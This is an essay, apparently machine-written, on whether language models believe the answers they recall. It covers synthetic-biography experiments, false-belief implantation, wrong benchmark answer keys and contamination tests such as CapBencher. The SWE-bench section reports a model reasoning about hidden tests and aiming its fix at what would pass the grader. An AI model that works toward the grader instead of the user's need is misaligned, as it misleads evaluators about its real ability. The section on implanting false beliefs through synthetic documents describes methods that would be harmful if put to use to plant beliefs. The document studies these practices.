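Tobias also understands why the theorem is true, because he has the abilities Hills describes even if he doesn't use them. A model in his position would know the answer and understand it, even though it took the answer from the key. If the examiner asks only whether the theorem is true, Tobias will give the same "yes" as a student who has no idea how to prove it.

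## Whether a model can use what it has memorized

Someone who knows a theorem can do more than repeat it. Similarly, a model that believes an answer should be able to use it, for instance to answer a differently worded question or to draw a conclusion. This is hard to test with ordinary facts, because a model that answers a reworded question may have seen that wording in training. Researchers therefore often train models on invented facts, because they then know every form in which each fact appeared in the training data.

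### A hundred thousand invented biographies

In 2023 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented 100,000 people for an early part of *Physics of Language Models*. Each person's six-sentence biography gave their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, so that it would learn what the questions meant, and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had trained on those people's biographies but not on any questions about them.

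When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model learned to reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, also failed. Training on more varied text greatly improved accuracy.

| Training text for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
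| One biography in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and random orders | 96.6% |
| One biography in a fixed order, with questions about other people mixed into the original training | 86.6% |

Mixing questions in with the biographies worked almost as well as varying the text, but the model learned in an odd order. It first learned the answers to the questions it saw, and only later connected them with the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to students preparing for an exam from past papers.

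The paper's abstract gives the accuracy without varied text as 0%, but the 9.7% is an average over all six kinds of question. The model got 33% of the birth dates right because the birth date always came straight after the person's name. It did poorly on the rest. Guessing also raised its score, since so many of the invented employers were in New York.

### Where the model stores a fact

To find out why varied text helped, Allen-Zhu and Li looked at the model's internal activity as it read a biography. They trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from that activity at six points, each just before one of the facts. If the model had linked the employer to the person, the classifier should have predicted the employer as soon as the name appeared.

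For models trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier's accuracy on the employer stayed at about 2% until the word immediately before the employer's name, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had stored something closer to a rule that a text with Anya's name, birth date, university and major continues with "Meta Platforms" than the fact that Anya works for Meta. A question about her employer supplies only her name, which isn't enough to trigger that continuation. After the model was trained on five varied and reordered biographies per person, the classifier could predict all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared.

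This is good evidence for part of the recitation view, that a model can memorize a full text without being able to use the information in it for anything else. But the same experiment counts against treating every memorized fact this way, because the model trained on varied biographies also learned everything from text, yet could answer questions.

Even a fact stored with the right name may be hard to use. In the *Physics of Language Models* paper on knowledge manipulation, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models until they could give everyone's birth month. After 25,000 example questions, the models still could not say whether the month was even-numbered unless they wrote it down first. Some could give a full birth date but struggled when asked for the year alone.

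Denying that such a model knows the month would be harsh, since people often have to say "October" to themselves before working out that it is the tenth month. The failures also occur when models answer without intermediate steps, and many current models write out their reasoning before they reply.

### The reversal curse

The models in the companion paper also scored almost 0% when they had to identify a person from facts about them, such as being born in Princeton on a certain day. Other researchers found the same failure at about the same time and called it the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of a model that learns that Alice's husband is Bob but can't name Bob's wife.

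*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the problem more carefully. Training presents a fact A R B, where R is a relation, and the test asks for A given B and the inverse relation R<sup>−1</sup>. Swapping A and B without inverting the relation isn't always a fair test, because "Berlin is a city" doesn't imply that a city is Berlin.

The reversal curse is now weaker evidence that models store sentences and not facts. It had looked like strong evidence because a person who couldn't name Bob's wife would hardly seem to believe that Alice and Bob were married. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and defined two notions, one close to having a string and the other close to being able to use it. Let g(q) be the share of a model's gradable answers to question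 q that are correct.

- A model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all of four questions, two in the original direction and two reversed, each pair in two different wordings.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and 11–12% when they reasoned. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages, but without reasoning it recalled only 63.3% of those it had encoded.

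The reversal curse is modest in these results. On facts it had encoded, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones, and reasoning reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that models have the association in both directions but have trouble retrieving it. Another possible explanation is that the options let a model use the direction it learned. When asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model that sees Oasis among the options can start from Oasis and recall the club.

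Changes to training can also reduce the reversal curse. Ma and colleagues changed the training data and raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversals from almost zero to 50%. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that one family of remedies works only if training makes the model predict the first name from the second. Its measurements suggest that the model then stores the two directions as separate entries. If so, the model can name either spouse when given the other without having a single belief about the couple. This would not matter to an interpretationist, who judges belief by behavior, but the two entries could become inconsistent if later training corrected only one of them.

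### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Answering questions in several forms is still a fairly low standard for belief. In October 2025 Stewart Slocum and colleagues proposed a higher one in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and used three measures of what they call belief depth.

1. Generality is whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. If it believes that cakes bake at 450°F, and not 350°F, this should affect the code it writes for a smart oven, its advice on safety in a bakery and its estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment.
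2. Robustness is whether the model keeps the claim under pressure. The researchers told it that it had recently learned something false, asked it to criticize a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
3. The third measure is whether the model's internal activity on the false claim resembles its activity on statements it has learned are true.

There were 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility.

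| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before they end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Slocum and colleagues compared three methods of implanting claims in a model. In the first, they wrote persuasive instructions to put before the conversation and kept the best of 20. In the second, they edited the model's weights directly to replace one association with another. In the third, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the claim for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

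Direct editing did badly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the others. Instructions got the model to apply a claim widely, but it tended to abandon the claim when challenged. Only the synthetic documents led the model to both use a claim widely and defend it, sometimes by trying to convince its opponent. Asking a second model, Qwen3-32B, to reason for longer before answering barely weakened the claims implanted this way.

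The egregious claims were the exception. After training on the inverse cube law of gravity, the model used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false in someone else's text. This conflicting behavior makes it hard to say what the model believes about gravity, and the question may have no single answer.

To test whether the model trained on documents was only pretending that a claim was true, the researchers compared it with an ordinary model told to pretend. The ordinary model gave the expected answers to open questions but did poorly when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning, whereas the model trained on documents mostly kept treating the claim as true.

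Evidence from inside the model is mixed. Standard classifiers, trained to tell true statements from false ones, generally label the documents' claims as true. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers specifically to detect implanted falsehoods. The classifiers detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't show that the model disbelieved a claim, since the classifiers may have responded to quirks in the synthetic documents, including an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

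The result most relevant to answer keys comes from an experiment in which Slocum and colleagues varied the number of kinds of document while keeping the total at 40,000. At one extreme, every document paraphrased a single description of the claim. A model trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about the claim almost as well as one trained on varied documents, but it was much less likely to use the claim in wider reasoning. A test with only direct questions would therefore not have revealed the difference.

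### Claims in the prompt and claims under pressure

A model can also take a claim from its prompt without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make one model believe any false fact they put in a marked part of its instructions. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact, then tested it with new false facts.

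The main measure counts a reply as a sign of belief only if the model acts on the fact and never mentions the prompt as its source. An untrained model usually went along with the fact but said where it came from, as a student might report an answer key without endorsing it. On simple questions, the rate of replies that counted was 0.09 for the untrained model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The belief was weaker than one implanted by training on documents about the fact itself, and the model often abandoned it when a user pushed back.

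Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and the rate rose further. They warn that the reward may have taught the model only not to mention its source. The same doubt applies to any behavioral test of belief once developers train on it. Sutradhar and Roger also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal activity. These words appeared much less in the trained model than in the original, which is some evidence of a real change.

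Even among facts a model learned in ordinary training, some beliefs are firmer than others. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define the stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = (number of statements x in X for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements in X)

Here X contains every other statement the model does not disbelieve, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the probability above which the model counts as believing a statement. A model might give equal probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable.

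The researchers estimated these probabilities from the internal activity of 12 models. Among beliefs that the models held with equal probability, the less stable ones changed more, on average, under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject area. A high probability for "Berlin" after a question about Germany is therefore not enough to show a settled belief.

The phrasing of the question can matter too. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements that contradicted what they had memorized about world capitals. Changing only the phrasing of the question shifted the rate at which a model relied on its memory by up to 80 percentage points. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing, but their questions contained nothing that conflicted with the memorized answer.

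### Learning by rote first

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that a fact learned in one fixed form can still become usable, though the biography experiments might suggest otherwise. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that had already trained on ordinary text, pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token. In one pair, Gene Finley and Cody Ross, the token stood for "mother", though the model was given no indication of this. After 20 passes over the pairs, the model correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions about the five relations in the experiment.

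Wu and colleagues then trained the model for one pass on half of the pairs, with a single wording of the question for each relation, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on new wordings rose to 76%. For invented books and their authors, eight passes on one pair with one question brought accuracy to about the same level. Accuracy after this later training was higher when the model had first memorized the pairs more thoroughly. On new wordings of the author question, it reached 35% after three passes of rote learning and 98% after ten.

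It is not obvious why this worked when Allen-Zhu and Li's fine-tuning had failed. Wu and colleagues' model had already been trained on a lot of varied text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Allen-Zhu and Li cite later work that found the same failure in a pretrained Llama model. The fact's position seems to matter more. Each pair put the second name right after the first, with only the token between them, so there were no other details for the model to associate it with. In the fixed biographies, the birth date was the fact closest to the name and also the one the model could best retrieve.

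What Wu and colleagues could recover was limited. Training the model on some reversed questions about mothers and children raised its accuracy on the others from 0 to only 26%. The model also had trouble combining two memorized facts, such as that A is the mother of B and that B studied at C. Thorough memorization raised its accuracy on questions that required this from 14% to 36%, compared with 95% when both facts were in the prompt.

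Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, used more natural text to compare verbatim memorization with factual learning. They generated news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events and mixed them into ordinary web text. Models learned to answer questions about the events better from these varied documents than from structured lists of the same facts. When the invented documents made up half or more of the training text, the models seemed only to memorize them word for word. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caution that some of the improvement on questions may have come from general familiarity with the fictional material rather than from learning the particular facts.

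### Whether recitation and recall share machinery

The evidence so far suggests that reciting a text and recalling a fact use overlapping parts of a model, so researchers may not be able to tell which one produced an answer by looking inside the model.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) divided the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, into components and ranked them by curvature. Curvature measures how sharply the model's errors grow when its weights change slightly in a given direction. Components that many texts rely on have high curvature on average. A component used for only a few memorized passages strongly affects those passages but hardly affects other text, so its average curvature is low.

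Removing the low-curvature components made the model recite much less training text. It also made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it could still find facts in a supplied document and reason logically. Merullo and colleagues suggest that factual recall and arithmetic depend on narrow, specialized structures, whether or not the model has memorized the item.

So an answer can depend on the same parts of the model as recitation and still be a fact the model can use. This kind of editing also wouldn't show where the "3" in the robe problem came from, because it damages both the stored text and the ability to add. But the findings concern whole classes of task, and individual facts may differ.

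*Guess or Recall?* (2025) explains in a review of earlier work that a memorized paragraph has no single location in a model. Certain words near the paragraph's beginning trigger recall, and the model fills in the gaps with its general ability to write. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found that the parts of a model that start a recitation can also continue it, but other parts can only continue it. A reworded benchmark question might therefore fail to trigger a stored solution that the model could have completed from its original first line.

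### An answer key in one wording or in many

None of these experiments used a leaked benchmark, so applying their results to answer keys takes some inference. Suppose the robe problem appears on hundreds of websites, always in the same words and with the same solution. The model will probably learn to produce "3" after that passage, but further copies may do little to connect the number with anything else. A benchmark item, unlike a biography, is already a question, so a test that repeats its original wording supplies the exact text that prompts the answer. A model that has memorized only that text and its answer can get full marks, but memorization won't help it work out how many such robes twelve bolts would make.

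Later training on other questions might still make the stored answer usable, as it did for the answer about Gene Finley's mother. The wording of the leaked copy hardly matters for an item like the capital of Germany, because the same fact appears in many other training texts.

If people have also discussed the robe problem in forums, explained it in blog posts and translated it, the model is much more likely to end up with something that behaves like a belief. Discussions that explain what the answer implies probably help more than paraphrases. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, paraphrases improved direct answers but did less for wider reasoning.

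Developers who clean their training data by searching for matching text remove the exact copies, from which a model learns the answer in its least usable form. They miss rewordings like the Chinese problems that NVIDIA's engineers found. These rewordings are the most likely to leave a model with a belief about the robe that it can use, even if it still can't work out the total for a different robe.

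## What models do when the answer key is wrong

A model that recites the answer key and a model that works out the answer give the same reply unless the key is wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a benchmark of simple arithmetic problems. Someone has 28 cookies and 86 candies, with the cookies divided equally among 14 bags. The question is how many bags of cookies there are. The answer is 14, but the key gives 2, the number of cookies in each bag.

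A model that replies "14" is tracking the truth, which means giving an answer because it is correct. A model that replies "2" may be tracking the key, which means giving the recorded answer because someone recorded it. (This is not a test of sensitivity, since the fact stays the same and only the record is off.)

### A reciter and a solver on the same test

Suppose a test has 1,000 items with four options each, and 65 of the answers in the key are wrong. A model that only recites the memorized key scores 1,000.

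A solver that has never seen the key is right 95% of the time and, when wrong, picks one of the three incorrect options at random. On the 935 items with correct keys, it matches the key 0.95 × 935 ≈ 888 times. On the 65 items with wrong keys, it matches only if it errs and picks the same wrong option as the key, which should happen 65 × 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 1.1 times. Its total score is therefore about 889.

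| Examinee | Matches on 935 correct keys | Matches on 65 wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure reciter | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |
| Solver that is always right | 935 | 0 | 935 |
| Solver that is right 95% of the time | 888 | 1 | 889 |
| The 95% solver after memorizing half the key | 912 | 33 | 945 |

The model that memorized half the key outscores the solver that never makes a mistake, so an evaluator who saw only the totals would rank them the wrong way round. The difference is obvious on the questions whose keys are wrong. The 95% solver would match five or more of those wrong keys only about once in 200 tests, so even five matches would be suspicious.

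This calculation assumes that the solver errs at random, which real solvers don't do. The assumption matters most where a mistake is easy to make.

### How many keys are wrong

Vendrow and colleagues searched for errors in samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They distinguished wrong keys from badly written questions, such as a GSM8K problem in which the number of cattle stalls changes from ten to twenty.

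Of 300 GSM8K items, 26 were badly written and only one had a wrong key. (The paper's text gives an overall error rate of 5% for GSM8K, but these counts come to 9%.) One wrong key in 300 would mean about four in the full test set of 1,319 items. A model that learned its answers from a key this accurate would rarely be right by luck. But GSM8K is nearly useless for distinguishing that model from one that solves the problems, because their answers would differ on only about four items.

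Vendrow and colleagues checked 270 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU and found two that were badly written and none with a wrong key. High-school mathematics is one of the benchmark's 57 subjects, and mathematics is probably among the easier ones to check, so the error rate in other subjects could be much higher. Gema and colleagues had earlier found enough errors in MMLU to change how models rank.

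Error rates are far higher in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by academics. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research company FutureHouse found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers or showed them to be misleading.

How the organizers chose questions may have contributed to this. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that they tried each question on several leading models and rejected those that the models answered correctly. A question with a wrong key usually passes this filter, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and that models correctly answer 80% of the rest. The filter keeps about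 190 questions with correct keys and nearly all of the 50 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 20%. Human experts then reviewed the questions, but The Decoder reports that they spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used specialists and models to check the entire exam. They accepted 668 items unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections changed only the question or the explanation, but wrong keys were common. Among the mathematics items that failed the first check, the reviewers judged 36.8% of the answers invalid. In one computer science item, a language model drafts text and an identical model decides whether to accept each word. The second model should in theory accept every word, but the key gave an acceptance rate below 1 because its author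 had allowed for small numerical differences between the routines that a graphics processor runs.

Their results also give some evidence about memorization. On the items whose question or answer they had changed, seven models scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions and between 43% and 52% on the corrected ones. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. If it had memorized the published keys, it would have done as well on the original versions of the faulty items as on the rest of the exam, but it scored 33% on the original exam as a whole. These models were therefore not simply reciting the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, though its answers had been public. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, partly because some corrections made an unanswerable question answerable, and partly because the reviewers had used disagreement between models and the key to help find errors.

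### Finding wrong keys from models' answers

Disagreement between models and the answer key can expose mistakes in human exams too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave models several statistics exams and reexamined every multiple-choice question for which at most one model matched the key. Two of the 25 keys in a high-school exam were wrong. Other reexamined questions had correct keys but were hard, or depended on an image or another question.

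Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed a more systematic method. Item response theory, which testing specialists devised for human exams, estimates the ability of the examinees and the properties of the items together, from a record of who got what right. In the version that Land and Bikel used, the probability that a model matches an item's key is

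P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The floor c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and the ceiling d is the chance that an extremely strong one does.

For an ordinary item, d is close to 1, because strong enough models nearly always get it right. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0, and compared how well each curve explained the models' answers:

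Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit. A positive Δℓ means the answers look more like those to an item on which more able models are less likely to match the key.

Land and Bikel applied the method to 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 and to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks were factual, including multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. The other four were preference benchmarks, where each item has a request and two or more replies, and the key records which reply is better. The method flagged 874 items. To check them, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read the reasoning of models that agreed with the key and of models that preferred another answer. GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as having wrong keys. Of all the flagged items, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared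 with 3% of the others.

Items were flagged because strong models disagreed on them, and GPT-5.4 is also a strong model, so its verdicts are not independent of the flags. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes agreed with the key when neither answer was clearly better. In one item with a plainly wrong key, the reply marked as preferred said that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan.

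The method flagged only five of the 1,317 GSM8K items, which fits the estimate of about four wrong keys based on Vendrow and colleagues' sample. Errors were more common in preference benchmarks, often because their builders had applied a mechanical rule, such as favoring any reply that met a formal constraint even if it missed the point of the request. Some benchmarks also contained wrong keys copied from older ones, so a model could learn a mistake from one benchmark and reproduce it on another that had never leaked.

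### The reward model that matched the errors

Six of the 114 models were reward models, which score other models' replies, usually to guide those models' training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the key on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for its peers. On factual questions, it didn't match wrong keys unusually often.

The other reward models' 38% is a better baseline for the 78% than the one match in 60 that the worked example would predict. Many preference items offer only two replies, so a model that gets such an item wrong always matches the wrong key.

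Land and Bikel suggest two explanations. The model trained on 40 million pairs of replies from public datasets, which may have included some of the benchmark items or their sources. Alternatively, its developers may have chosen training data and versions of the model that did well on these benchmarks, which would reward matching the benchmarks' mistakes as well as their correct answers. Land and Bikel could not tell which explanation was right because the developers had not released the training data. They also say a model might share a benchmark's rule of thumb for some other reason, so they treat the agreement as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a leak.

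Under both main explanations, the model tracks the answer key to some extent, but only the first requires it to have seen the benchmark items.

### Software tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests as its answer key. The model receives a description of a software bug and the unrepaired code, but not the tests. It solves the task if its repair passes all the tests. The tests come from the original human repair, so they can require details that the description doesn't mention.

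In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks, which amounts to at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
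| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail for choosing another name. In another task, the original fix addressed three problems and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

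The original repair does work, so these tests are not wrong in the way that "2" is wrong for the number of bags. But they separate models in much the same way, because they reject other correct solutions. However skilled a model is at fixing bugs, it can only guess or remember which name the original programmer chose.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them involved Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The tests required a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such an option around version 4.1 or 4.2 and that hidden tests would check the new behavior. It then implemented the option.

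OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized material. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one Django bug from a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in another fix and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new code, the line numbers where it belonged, and details from the task's description.

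### Whether recalling the release notes was cheating

OpenAI counts the `edit_only` episode as a sign of contamination. But GPT-5.2 remembered a true fact about Django, which the framework's release notes describe so that programmers can learn it, and which comes from people in a position to know it. GPT-5.2 also connected the option to the task and wrote code for it, rather than just repeating a sentence from the notes. An engineer who remembered the option would get credit for knowing Django well. By the tests for belief that Sperber and the interpretationists suggest, this looks like something the model believed, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't count as knowledge by testimony.

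This could be called cheating because the code in the task dates from before the option existed. An engineer fixing the bug at the time could not have read the release notes for a later version. GPT-5.2 was in effect recalling the result of the work it had been asked to do. It also mentioned the hidden tests, which suggests it was working out what would pass the grader as well as what the user needed. But cheating usually involves breaking a rule, and nobody had told GPT-5.2 not to use information about later versions.

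The recall can be real knowledge and still make the test result misleading. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model is familiar with Django 4.1, `edit_only` tests that, and GPT-5.2 answered it fairly. But SWE-bench Verified uses the task as a sample of software repair in general. The success is misleading for that purpose, because a company's private code has no public release notes where a model could have learned the next change. Reproducing a whole repair from an identification number is a worse sign, because the model is then remembering the answer itself.

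### Word senses that experts corrected

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, by Philippov, Salman and colleagues, gives evidence for the opposite conclusion. The task is to decide which of a word's dictionary senses fits a sentence. The standard benchmark has been public since 2017 and a corrected version since 2022, so both answer keys could easily have entered training data.

Philippov and colleagues used models to pick out 363 suspicious items among the 4,917 in the 2022 version, then had three professional lexicographers judge each one independently. The reviewers did not see the existing key, and two of them had to agree on a new one. They changed 211 keys and removed 56 items that had no defensible answer. In one item, American companies buy stakes in two of ten "auctioned fields". The old key gave the sense of enclosed farmland, and the reviewers chose the sense of an area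 with something valuable underground, such as an oil field.

The models' answers stayed the same while the key changed, so any difference in score came from the key. If a model had memorized the old keys, correcting them should have lowered its score.

| System | Items that became right | Items that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 190 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 177 | 17 |
| ConSeC | 113 | 79 |
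| BEM | 95 | 79 |

GPT-5.5 had matched the old, mistaken key on only 5 of the 211 items, and these are the items that became wrong. This figure is much less impressive than it looks, because Philippov and colleagues sent an item to the lexicographers only if at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disputed its key. If GPT-5.5 had memorized a wrong key and repeated it, the lexicographers would probably never have reviewed that item.

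The result for Claude Fable 5 is more informative because the model played no part in choosing the items and came out only after the selection. It matched just 17 of the 211 old keys, or 8%. (Claude Opus 4.8 answered the 18 items that Fable declined.) A model reciting the 2022 keys would have matched far more of them, whichever model had chosen the items. Philippov and colleagues call the result evidence, not proof, and note that it concerns memory of the published keys, not of how people use the words.

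ConSeC and BEM are older systems that learned the task from a separate collection of labeled text. They matched 79 of the mistaken keys, or 37%, which would look like a leak from a language model. But when the researchers relabeled that training collection with newer models and retrained the systems, their scores rose by several points, even on test sets the relabeling hadn't touched. The old training labels probably contained some of the same kinds of error as the test, so the systems could have learned to make the annotators' mistakes without seeing their answers to the test.

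### CapBencher and answers chosen at random

Benchmark builders can also deliberately write keys that a model can't reliably match just by knowing the truth. They could publish false answers, but any model that trained on them might learn something false. *CapBencher* describes a method that avoids this by giving each question several correct answers and publishing only one, chosen at random.

*How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?*, an earlier paper on the method by Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, uses the question "What is 3 times 6?" The modified version tells the model to randomly add 1 to its answer or subtract 1. Both 19 and 17 are then correct, but the published key gives only 19. The key doesn't reveal the answer to the original question, since 19 could have come from 18 or from 20.

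A model that can multiply but has never seen the key will match it half the time. This holds even if the model always adds 1 instead of choosing randomly, because it then matches only the items for which the benchmark's builders happened to add 1. So without information about the key, no model can have an expected score above 50%, however capable it is.

Because of this limit, an ordinary binomial test can detect a leak. If a benchmark has n items, and p is the highest share a model could expect to match without a leak, the probability of matching x or more by chance is at most

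P(X ≥ x) = Σ<sub>k=x</sub><sup>n</sup> C(n, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 1,000 items and p = 0.5, this gives the results below. The last column shows how much of the key a model that solves every problem would need to have memorized to reach each score on average.

| Items matched | Chance of doing at least this well without a leak | Share of the key memorized |
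|---|---|---|
| 510 | 27% | 2% |
| 527 | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| 550 | 0.09% | 10% |
| 600 | Less than one in a billion | 20% |

By the usual 5% standard, 527 matches would raise suspicion. The test is therefore very sensitive for strong models, but it can miss a weaker one. For example, a model that can solve 60% of the problems and has memorized 30% of the key would match the 300 items it memorized. Of the other 700, it would solve 420 and match half of those, for a total of 510, which is below the threshold.

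It helps to lower the limit further. Ishida and colleagues suggest telling the model to add a number chosen at random from 1, 5, 10 and 15, which reduces the highest expected score to 25%. The same weaker model would then match about 405 items, far above the limit of 250. But a lower limit leaves less room to measure real differences in ability. With the 50% limit, models ranked in nearly the same order on the modified benchmarks as on the originals.

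In experiments, the test detected leaks in several models and benchmarks, including some where the model had been trained on a translation of the items. It also detected the overfitting to a private benchmark that arises when developers who never see the key submit many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. A score above the limit therefore shows that information about the key has reached the model, but not that the model memorized any text.

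The extra matches can't come from better arithmetic, because 17 and 19 are equally correct. A model that replies "19" from memory is still correct, and may know that 19 is an acceptable answer. The test detects that the model also has information about which acceptable answer the builders happened to publish.

### Shared mistakes and misprints

Wrong keys in ordinary benchmarks are harder to interpret, because the people who write keys often make natural mistakes. Whoever gave 2 as the number of bags probably divided 28 by 14 without rereading the question. A model that had never seen the key could do the same. If it made the same mistake as the key writer on 40% of the 65 wrong keys in the worked example, it would match 26 of them and appear to have memorized much of the test.

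Models also share mistakes. One of the word-sense items refers to a "180-page negotiation text". All three leading models in the study chose the sense in the old key, a discussion meant to produce an agreement, while all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating. On the difficult items, the models agreed with one another much more than the experts did. Philippov and colleagues attribute this agreement to overlapping training data and don't count it as evidence that the models are right.

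Shared mistakes can even make a correct key look wrong. Land and Bikel's method flagged six items in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose keys specialists had written and checked. Weak models answered these items almost at random, and stronger models converged on the same plausible alternative, which is also the pattern a wrong key produces. If most models share the mistake in a key, a search based on disagreement with the key will miss it. Researchers have mostly found wrong keys that strong models reject, so estimates based on those keys may understate how often an honest solver matches a wrong one.

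Land and Bikel partly addressed this problem by comparing similar models. A mistake that all models tend to make should raise the whole group's agreement with the answer key, not just one model's. CapBencher avoids the problem altogether because a common misconception cannot help a model match a randomly chosen answer.

A model that clearly took a wrong answer from the key may still have believed that answer. A student who learns a date from a misprinted textbook will give the wrong date in an exam and believe it, and nobody would conclude that the student was only reciting. Similarly, the pure reciter in the worked example might believe all 1,000 of its answers, including the 65 wrong ones. Its matches with the wrong keys show where it got its answers, which is what an evaluator needs to find out, but not whether it believes them.

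Repeating an error from the answer key counts for more against an examinee who had another way to get the answer. A student who has read about a battle in only one source can't be expected to notice that the date given there is wrong. The cookie problem, however, states the number of bags in its first sentence. A model that answers "2" because it remembers the key has not used the information in the question, even if it could have corrected the answer by rereading it.

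## Whether models can derive the answers they recall

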